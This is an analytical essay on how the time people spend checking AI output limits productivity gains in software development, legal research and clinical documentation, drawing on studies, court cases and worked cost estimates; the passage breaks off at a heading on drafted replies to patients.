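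AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That figure doesn't measure how much help the AI needed. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI produced the other 12% or so without such help. That help can mean specifying a change, correcting it halfway or writing part of it, so the 88% isn't an error rate or a share of working time.

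The author's check can take longer than the AI takes to write the code. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, and one estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. If that one estimate is typical, halving the review time would save more than making generation instant, as with the one-page brief. Some teams now focus on rules that a machine can enforce, so that a forbidden pattern stops the program from building and no reviewer has to spot it.

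Authors also have to see their changes through review. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on AI in software development, cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of the author's active time per change between sending it for review and submitting it. Like time spent specifying, waiting and checking, that hour limits the speedup. If a change takes three hours to write by hand and one hour to see through review, the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 4 however fast the AI writes, even before counting the reviewer's time.

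### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so most firms should expect smaller gains than it achieved.

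The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. New hires do not explain the rise, since the 246 people active in both periods increased their output by slightly more than the overall average.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, AI tools outside the usage logs or something unrelated could have caused it, so He and colleagues put the effect of AI between about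 1.5 and 2.09 times. Developers also chose when to start, so the lower figure is uncertain too.

A public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. These checks make it unlikely that developers were merely gaming the count, but they don't measure the value of the additional code.

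The count partly reflects the time spent on review, because the reviewers were also developers and reading a colleague's code left them less time to write their own. If they had reviewed every change as carefully as before, their own output would probably have risen by less.

### What happened to review

The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

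| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI or other automated reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The shares don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. On that scale, the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that received a comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. People did more reviewing in total, but their colleagues' output grew much faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment about twice as many as before.

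Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments from people, but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes waiting, so it doesn't show how many extra minutes reviewers spent. The labelled changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison could not adjust for.

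Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there.

These results may mean that the company had been reviewing too much. Even before the mandate, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and if those approvals rarely caught anything, replacing some of them with an automated check did little harm. Under Lijo's model of checking, an organisation should do this with low-risk work, and Meta does it deliberately with its RADAR system.

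The other reading is that the costs have not shown up yet. Developers undo a change when somebody quickly notices a failure, so counting undone changes misses code that works today but makes the program harder to modify next year. With fewer people reading the code, fewer may notice a problem at all. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had recently introduced.

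The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but we can't tell from it which interpretation is right. The most recent and heaviest use of AI has had the least time to cause problems, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents. The company could find out by having skilled people thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that only a machine had reviewed and count the serious errors.

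### The review-capacity formula

Li Gan, an economist, offers a simple formula for how much of a growing pile of output gets checked. In the notation used here, the formula from Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, is:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × C ÷ N

Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do regardless of the amount of output. N is the number of items, and C is review capacity, the number of items whose remaining checks people have time to do. The checked share cannot exceed 1, so the formula applies only when C is smaller than N.

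In Gan's example, machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the items. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of items doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, people have time for only a quarter of them, and the checked share falls to 40%.

A team in this position can restore the 60% by doubling its review capacity or automating more of the checking. Solving the formula for m shows that the second option would require machines to do about 47% of the checking instead of 20%. If machines could do all of it, the extra output would not add to the reviewers' work.

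The company's records fit the formula quite well. The load per reviewer roughly doubled. If only a review with a written comment counts as a proper examination, and machines can do none of this work (m = 0), the share of pull requests that received a commented review should have fallen from 39% to about 19%. It fell to 21%. The match is rough, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on and because the pull requests had also grown longer, which should have slowed reviewers down.

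The formula doesn't measure how much damage the unchecked items do. Checking 40% of changes may catch most of the serious errors if reviewers pick out the riskiest ones, but not if they take whatever is at the top of the list. The formula also treats capacity as fixed, although firms can hire or train people. Gan points out that people learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that hands junior tasks to AI may have fewer skilled reviewers some years later, though nobody has tested that prediction.

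### How reviewers treat AI-written changes

Reviewers report being overstretched. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. Respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived compared that experience with reviewing code now.

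| Experience of reviewers since AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who cannot explain their own change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack necessary context | 20% | 47% |

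The remaining respondents saw no change. AI has made one part of the reviewer's job easier by writing better descriptions of changes than many developers did. But when the author can't explain the code, the reviewer has to work out what it is for as well as whether it works. The author saves time by leaving that work to the reviewer, which is displaced checking. One interviewee complained of having more responsibility as a reviewer while authors had none.

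Automated review has not clearly eased the pressure on reviewers. Some 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and most of those who answered a question about its effects thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Overloaded reviewers are probably more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools fail. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

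Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to complete a round of AI review before submitting a change. This would shift some of the work back to the author, whose recorded time would then include it.

Reviewers also say they demand more evidence for AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% started with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. When some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for one written by a person. Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient. For AI-written changes, 55% said their own reasoning through the critical cases was sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written ones. More of them would also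 rewrite part of the AI-written code to check it, which brings the effort of checking close to that of doing the work.

People may not do what they say they would. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Telling them that an AI had written it had no measurable effect on their decisions, but more complicated code led them to accept more wrong revisions. At the company that doubled its output, people were about as likely to review an AI-written pull request as any other, and when they did, they usually approved it without comment. Reviewers may want to spend longer on each AI-written change but end up spending less because there are so many more changes to review.

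### From merged code to software that people use

A merged change benefits nobody until the team releases it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the most widely used site for storing and sharing code, and measured their output at each stage, before and after they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when AI tools were less common or less capable.

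The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task and open a pull request. The last column of the table applies the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the autocomplete results.

| Stage | All three generations | Autocomplete only | Model for autocomplete |
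|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +1,630% | +228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | +290% | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +180% | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests opened | +150% | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +50% | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +30% | +10% | +9% |

Developers who adopt a tool may be entering a busy period. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise among subscribers to a paid GitHub plan and rose 23% among people who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs. So busy periods may explain some of the 180%, but not most of it.

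In the model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is zero for bicycle frames and wheels, because spare frames are useless without more wheels, and very high for two brands of flour. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for code and human effort, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, teams would change the ratio of the two by only about 2.5%.

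When the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The weight θ, estimated at 0.75, describes how strongly each stage depends on the one before. The exponent ρ is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, or −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54 for files, an increase of 54%. Substituting 1.54 for A gives 1.30 for commits, and repeating this step gives the remaining rows of the table.

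Even if the amount of code were unlimited, the formula would let the number of files grow by only 59%, because A^ρ would be zero. After four more stages, releases would grow by 9.5%, hardly more than the 9% that the model predicts for the actual increase in code. More code from the same people barely helps if they have no more time for the later stages. For interactive agents, the model underpredicts growth in files, commits and pull requests, which suggests that these agents also help with some of the later work. For autonomous agents, its prediction is close for commits but far too low for pull requests, which these agents open themselves.

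The model's close fit for autocomplete is weak evidence by itself, because Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five numbers. The model also holds human effort fixed at every stage, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more reviewing.

### How much of the gap is checking?

Human effort in this model includes coordination and design decisions as well as checking. The figure of 0.25 therefore does not measure how much of the gap between commits and releases comes from time spent checking code, and several other factors could explain part of the gap.

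Part of the gap comes from what the measures count. A release that contains three times as many improvements still counts as one release, and a developer can triple the work on a single project without starting another. Demirer and colleagues also measured growth relative to each person's earlier output, so they had to leave out everyone with no earlier releases. That removed most of the developers, including any who published their first program because AI made it possible.

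Other human work, such as deciding what to build next, finding out what users need and planning the release, explains some of the rest. The company that doubled its output offers a partial comparison, because it let much of its human review lapse. Its number of pull requests tripled while the share it merged fell only from 91% to 85%, although changes took longer to get through. Review was a bottleneck there only to the extent that the company required it. But merged changes are not necessarily released, and He and colleagues did not measure how much more the company's customers received.

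Weak demand is a third possibility. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome extension store. New apps in the Apple store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

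These apps may be poor because their makers did too little testing and polishing, in which case more checking would help. Or users may lack the time for more apps or a way to find them, in which case better checking would not change much. Demirer and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Weak demand cannot directly explain unreleased code, which users never see, but developers who expect no audience may not bother to release what they have written.

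There is good evidence that human work after the code is written limits how much AI adds to finished software, but that evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on checking alone. Estimating that percentage would require logging the hours people spend on review, testing, planning and waiting, with and without AI, for the same set of changes.

### Putting a price on the result

The company's figures are good enough for a rough estimate of the break-even error cost. If a developer works 160 hours a month and completes 21.2 pull requests, each takes about 7.5 hours, including meetings and reviewing. If AI raises output by the more cautious factor of 1.46, each takes about 5.2 hours, a saving of 2.4 hours. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool by then. That is roughly $19 for each pull request, which is small compared with the value of the developer's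 time.

If lighter review lets through five more errors per 100 pull requests, the break-even point is 2.4 ÷ 0.05, or about 48 hours per error. With 20 more errors per 100, it is 12 hours. Many bugs take less time to fix, but a failure that stops customers from using the product can take far more. The numbers of extra errors are invented because nobody has measured them, and the estimate treats every pull request as equally valuable. It also credits AI for the extra days that developers worked.

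Bhati proposes a different measure, called the verification tax:

verification tax = (automated testing + review + security checks + rework) ÷ generation cost

If a change costs $5 to generate and $100 to test, review and repair, the ratio of the second cost to the first is 20. Bhati intends this ratio to alert managers to costs that the bill for AI tools leaves out, but has not measured it anywhere.

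A high value may mean that the AI produces weak code or that the work is risky and deserves expensive checks. A low value can be worse, because it may mean that reviewers have started approving changes without reading them. If that cuts review costs by $80, the ratio drops from 20 to 4, although nothing has improved. Bhati warns about this and recommends lowering the cost of checking only while holding reliability constant.

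The ratio can mislead in two other ways. It leaves out the cost of errors that reach users, so a team that stops checking sees its score improve while its losses appear elsewhere. It also falls when generation becomes more expensive. At the company that doubled its output, spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. Its verification tax would have fallen by about 90% even if reviewers had worked exactly as before.

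## Working the estimate for legal work

Lawyers have no automated tests to catch errors in a court filing and often can't correct them afterward, whereas software tests catch many bugs before release and teams can usually fix a bug later. The lawyer signs the filing and is personally responsible for every citation and statement in it. The judge reads it, as do the opposing lawyers, who are paid to find its weaknesses. Citing one invented case can lead to a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs or a suspension.

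Using an AI tool does not reduce this responsibility. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association and four states that tells lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. Some states are going further, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

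*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists five options for a lawyer when checking takes a lot of work: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to check, check everything even if that means redoing the work, or check what is feasible and accept the remaining risk. In Lijo's model of checking, a sufficiently accurate tool needs no checking, but professional rules don't allow a lawyer to skip review altogether.

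### Three questions about every citation

Legal arguments rest on authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. For each case that an AI draft cites, the lawyer needs to know whether the case exists, whether the draft describes it accurately, whether it is still good law, and whether it is the best authority available.

Checking whether a case exists takes seconds, because a legal database either returns it or doesn't. A chatbot is no substitute for the database. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* warns that Google's AI summaries can describe a nonexistent case in detail when given only its citation.

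Checking whether the case supports the claim takes minutes, since the lawyer has to find the passage and read enough around it to understand what the court decided. A program can compare a quotation with the original, but it can't reliably judge whether the decision supports the argument.

The last question takes much longer. Databases help with part of it by flagging cases that later courts have overruled or criticised, but the lawyer still has to work out whether the criticism affects the point at issue. To find out whether the draft has missed a better case, the lawyer has to search for one, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

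AI tools can do some of this checking, but they raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, with tools for looking things up, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. A false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to check, so such a tool is useful as an extra check. But every model struggled with the subtler errors, so a lawyer who read only the flagged citations would miss some of them.

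### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

On 9 April 2026 the prominent Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologised to the judge for errors that included AI "hallucinations". The firm's list of errors ran to three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

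The firm had policies and training on AI use. Dietderich wrote that staff had not followed them, and a second review also missed the errors, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026). Looking up the nonexistent case would have taken less than a minute. Instead, the opposing lawyers found it and the judge had to deal with it. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm then reviewed all its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

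The economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses the motion as an example in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), where he argues that the need for checking will hold back productivity. The motion is good evidence that a written policy and a second reader can both fail, even at a firm that can afford them. But it made the news because it went wrong, and it doesn't show how much time the firm saves on correct filings.

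### What the counts of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving invented citations and other false AI-generated material. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from October, gives a total of 2,203, of which 1,264 date from 2026.

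Most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries on 12 October and found 885 of this kind and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

The counts don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. The 361 cases would be 0.36% of these filings if US lawyers had used AI for 100,000 filings in 2026, and 0.004% if they had used it for 10 million. Charlotin also counts only decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI, and says the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

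The rise could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check less, or that courts have become more alert. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains it, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because judges and opponents find invented cases while a lawsuit is under way, and few people go back to check the citations in a brief from 2023.

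The counts do show that hundreds of lawyers have filed documents without doing a check that takes seconds. New cases are still appearing more than three years after a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because they lose more by not checking. The new cases show that this incentive does not work on everyone. The fines are often modest. The median was $3,000 in the 158 US lawyer cases for which Vaquill AI found a dollar figure, although the largest was over $110,000.

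People who represent themselves pass much of the checking to others. AI makes it easier for them to draft a complaint, but *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. The other side and the court spend time reading those complaints, and no estimate of the filer's saved time includes it.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

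The most cited error rates are from 2024. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools that look up legal sources before answering, which some vendors had advertised as a cure for hallucinations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The hallucination rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support them, and a lawyer can't find those errors just by confirming that the cited source exists.

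Both companies have since released new products, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out, so the 2024 figures don't describe today's tools. Newer tools still make mistakes. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors in a filing by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall.

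By October 2025, AI tools were outscoring lawyers on some research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared a group of lawyers with four AI products on 200 questions about US law. The lawyers were accurate 71% of the time and the AI products between 79% and 81%. ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, scored 80%. Lawyers' own research therefore has a substantial error rate. But lawyers are more likely to misread a real case than to invent one, and courts punish invention more severely. A tool can make fewer errors than a lawyer overall and still invent more cases.

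### What the experiments timed

Trials of AI in legal work mostly use law students. For *Lawyering in the Age of AI* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 59 students each do four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. One of the researchers graded each task without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
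| Draft a complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Draft a contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Write a section of a staff handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Write a memo to a client | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

Only the contract's improvement in quality was too large to put down to chance. Choi and colleagues told the students to stop when they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervising attorney, so the times include the students' own checking but not the supervisor's. The trial also required very little legal research, because the students received the legal rules for the complaint, the terms of the contract and the four cases for the memo. Only the handbook task required them to look up the law. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how long it takes to check 25 citations that an AI tool has found.

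A later trial used better tools and counted hallucinations. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 students six assignments to do with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that draws on a database of sources. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), students finished five of the six assignments faster with AI, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Graders rated the AI-assisted work higher on four assignments, mainly for clarity, organisation and professionalism, but the evidence that it was more accurate was mixed.

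Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Finishing in 37% less time allows about 59% more work in the same period, so the larger figures presumably include the higher grades.

The students' completion times include any checking they did, but some errors got through. The work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI, the latter about the same as with no AI. If the assignments were split evenly, each group covered about 254 pieces of work, so o1-preview had roughly one hallucination for every 23 pieces.

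In 2026 four Minnesota law professors ran a trial in which checking was easier, because students worked from five supplied sources. Some of the roughly 100 students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise a legal rule from those sources. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that these students finished faster and that their work was 50% to 70% better. They also did better on a follow-up memo that everyone wrote without AI. When all the students then had 20 minutes to revise their memos with AI, weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. The students who wrote these stronger drafts knew the material and could have rejected the changes, so knowing a subject is not enough if there is too little time to check.

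### Does checking cancel the saving?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the cost of checking often offsets the efficiency lawyers gain from AI. Yuvaraj defines the net value of AI as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of checking by hand, and claims that any increase in the gain brings a matching increase in the need to check. The argument is that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and don't reveal how they reached an answer, so lawyers, who must stand behind everything they submit, have to verify all of it. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

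It isn't clear why checking time should rise in proportion to the productivity gain. A tool that drafts twice as fast doesn't double the number of citations in a memo. Yuvaraj argues that it rises because mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more. But in Lijo's model, when an error wastes ten times as much time, the best checking time only doubles, from 12 minutes to 24. This leaves the narrower claim that, for some legal work, checking takes about as long as doing the work.

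Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique by a practising lawyer, objects that Yuvaraj offers no timings, that lawyers have always checked work by juniors and colleagues, and that people make mistakes too. A reader with more than 30 years in practice replied that conventional research does not send lawyers looking for cases that don't exist, and that part of the burden is finding what the AI left out. The second point is stronger, because lawyers can use a database to spot an invented case in seconds, but not to list the cases that a draft should have cited.

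Checking cancels much less of the saving in work that doesn't depend on finding law, such as document review, where lawyers sort through the files that each side in a lawsuit must hand over. Lawyers can check random samples from each category of AI output instead of every item, as *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes. Reading 100,000 documents at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours, while reading a sample of 3,000 would take 50. A sample gives a good estimate of the error rate but can easily miss the one email that decides the case, so lawyers still need to read the important documents themselves. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 17 people who work in public defence, found the most promise in reviewing large volumes of evidence and much less in legal research.

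Drafting from facts the lawyer supplied is another example. A lawyer who has just agreed a price and a completion date will notice if the contract gets them wrong, and has no cases to look up. In the trial by Choi and colleagues, the contract task had the largest percentage saving in time and the clearest improvement in quality.

Summaries are quick to check if the lawyer has already read the document, such as when turning a long contract into a one-page note for a client. They help less with unread documents. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries made no difference. The students could judge a highlighted passage in place, but they had to go back to the complaint to check a summary. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default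 Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that combined highlights with citations for reviewing uncontested debt cases, and found that people worked faster and more accurately.

### One research memo, with numbers

In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the lawyer Stephen Embry imagines a piece of research that takes 10 hours by hand. An AI tool produces a version with 25 citations, and Embry suggests checking them could easily take eight hours or more. The table works through the same example with invented but plausible times.

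| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading cases, and writing the memo | 600 | – |
| Specifying the task and waiting | – | 20 |
| Looking up whether the 25 cases exist | – | 10 |
| Reading whether they support the memo (8 minutes each) | – | 200 |
| Checking whether they are still good law (2 minutes each) | – | 50 |
| Searching for better authorities | – | 90 |
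| Repairing the draft | – | 50 |
| **Total** | **600** | **420** |

The tool saves three hours, worth about $1,050 at the $349 hourly rate that *Parthenon Law* (2026) uses for a human lawyer. If the firm bills by the hour, the client gets this saving while the firm bears the risk of an error.

The result depends mostly on how long it takes to read a case and decide whether it supports the memo. If this takes more than about 15 minutes per citation, the tool saves no time. Embry's eight hours come to about 19 minutes per citation for looking up and reading the cases. At that rate, the AI-assisted memo would take 90 minutes longer than one written by hand. Yuvaraj and the Slaw critic could settle much of their disagreement by timing this step.

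*Parthenon Law*, which describes a system of legal AI agents, shows how much leaving out checking can change an estimate. It estimates that a lawyer takes 12.6 hours on an average matter and the system about ten minutes, a speedup of roughly 70 times. The paper acknowledges that a lawyer still has to review the draft, but the ten minutes don't include that review. If the review took two hours, the speedup would be less than six times.

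If the lawyer skips the lookup and an invented case ends up in a court filing, answering the judge and rechecking other filings might take 40 hours, or about $14,000, and the median fine adds $3,000. The total is $17,000, not counting lost clients or a suspension. The lookup takes 10 minutes, worth $58, so it pays if more than about one memo in 290 contains an invented case that would reach the court. Students using o1-preview left a hallucination in roughly one piece of work in 23. Even if only a quarter of those were invented cases and opponents noticed only half of them, the lookup would still be worth doing.

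Reading all 25 cases costs about $1,160. If a misdescribed case in a filing also cost $17,000, reading them all would be worth it if more than 7% of drafts contained one, which is likely with 25 citations. But the memo might only help a partner decide whether a claim is worth a closer look. If a mistake at that stage would waste two hours, or about $700, reading every case costs more than the mistake. The lawyer could instead look up all 25, read only the three that the conclusion depends on, and tell the partner which ones nobody has read.

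## Working the estimate for medicine

Clinicians, like lawyers, answer for whatever they sign, but what checking involves depends on how they use AI. A doctor can compare a drafted visit note with their memory of a conversation that ended minutes ago. To check a drafted reply to a patient's message, they may have to open the patient's record. Checking a suggested diagnosis means thinking through the case again. A radiologist reading a mammogram needs only seconds to inspect an area the software has marked, but still has to search the rest of the image for anything it missed.

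### Visit notes drafted from recordings

An ambient AI scribe records a consultation and writes a draft note for the medical record, which the clinician corrects and signs. Unlike dictation software, it also interprets the conversation. It can therefore leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something nobody said, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out.

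*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a clinic that works in Dutch, describes errors made by the scribe. It turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, or plant care. It also added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a draft after a patient described their history of cancer. Any doctor would catch the first error. The second is more dangerous because it reads like ordinary medical prose, and a colleague who opens the note a month later can't tell that nobody gave the advice. Omissions are even harder to catch because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

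In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or no scribe for two months. The record system logged how long they spent on notes. Nabla cut that time by 9.5% compared with the control group, with an interval from 2% to 17%. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Microsoft had reported a 24% cut at one health system, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*. The trial's results work out to 23 seconds saved per note with Nabla and 5 with DAX, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*.

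The logs should capture most of the time physicians spent correcting drafts, so these estimates include checking. But the logs don't separate correcting from writing, so the trial gives no figure for correction time alone.

The averages cover all visits, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of theirs. If the saving came entirely from those visits, it was about 78 seconds for each one. Using the scribe for every visit might not triple the average, because physicians may have chosen it for the visits it suited best.

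Other studies found larger savings. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a trial that gave every clinician a scribe, starting at randomly assigned times. Documentation fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, with no loss of note quality. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study by Rotenstein and colleagues that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others at the same five institutions. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They may have spent part of the saved time on other work in the record system, though the margins of error overlap.

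In two studies, the headline figure exceeded the time saved. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit by hand and 11.2% with a scribe, a 69% reduction. But the whole visit, including time to review and edit the AI's note, was not significantly shorter. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week, but logs for the most frequent users showed savings of 13.6 minutes a day, a little over an hour a week.

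Clinicians can benefit in ways that an estimate of net time saved leaves out. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, DAX users saved almost no time, yet their task-load score fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale relative to the control group. They also reported less exhaustion. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have affected their answers, but listening to a patient without having to type is plausibly less tiring.

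The estimate also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. Some emergency departments already employ human scribes, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison covering 710 visits in which physicians spent more time on notes with an AI scribe than with a human one. A department that switches from human to AI scribes may save on wages but use more of its doctors' time.

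### Drafted replies to patients

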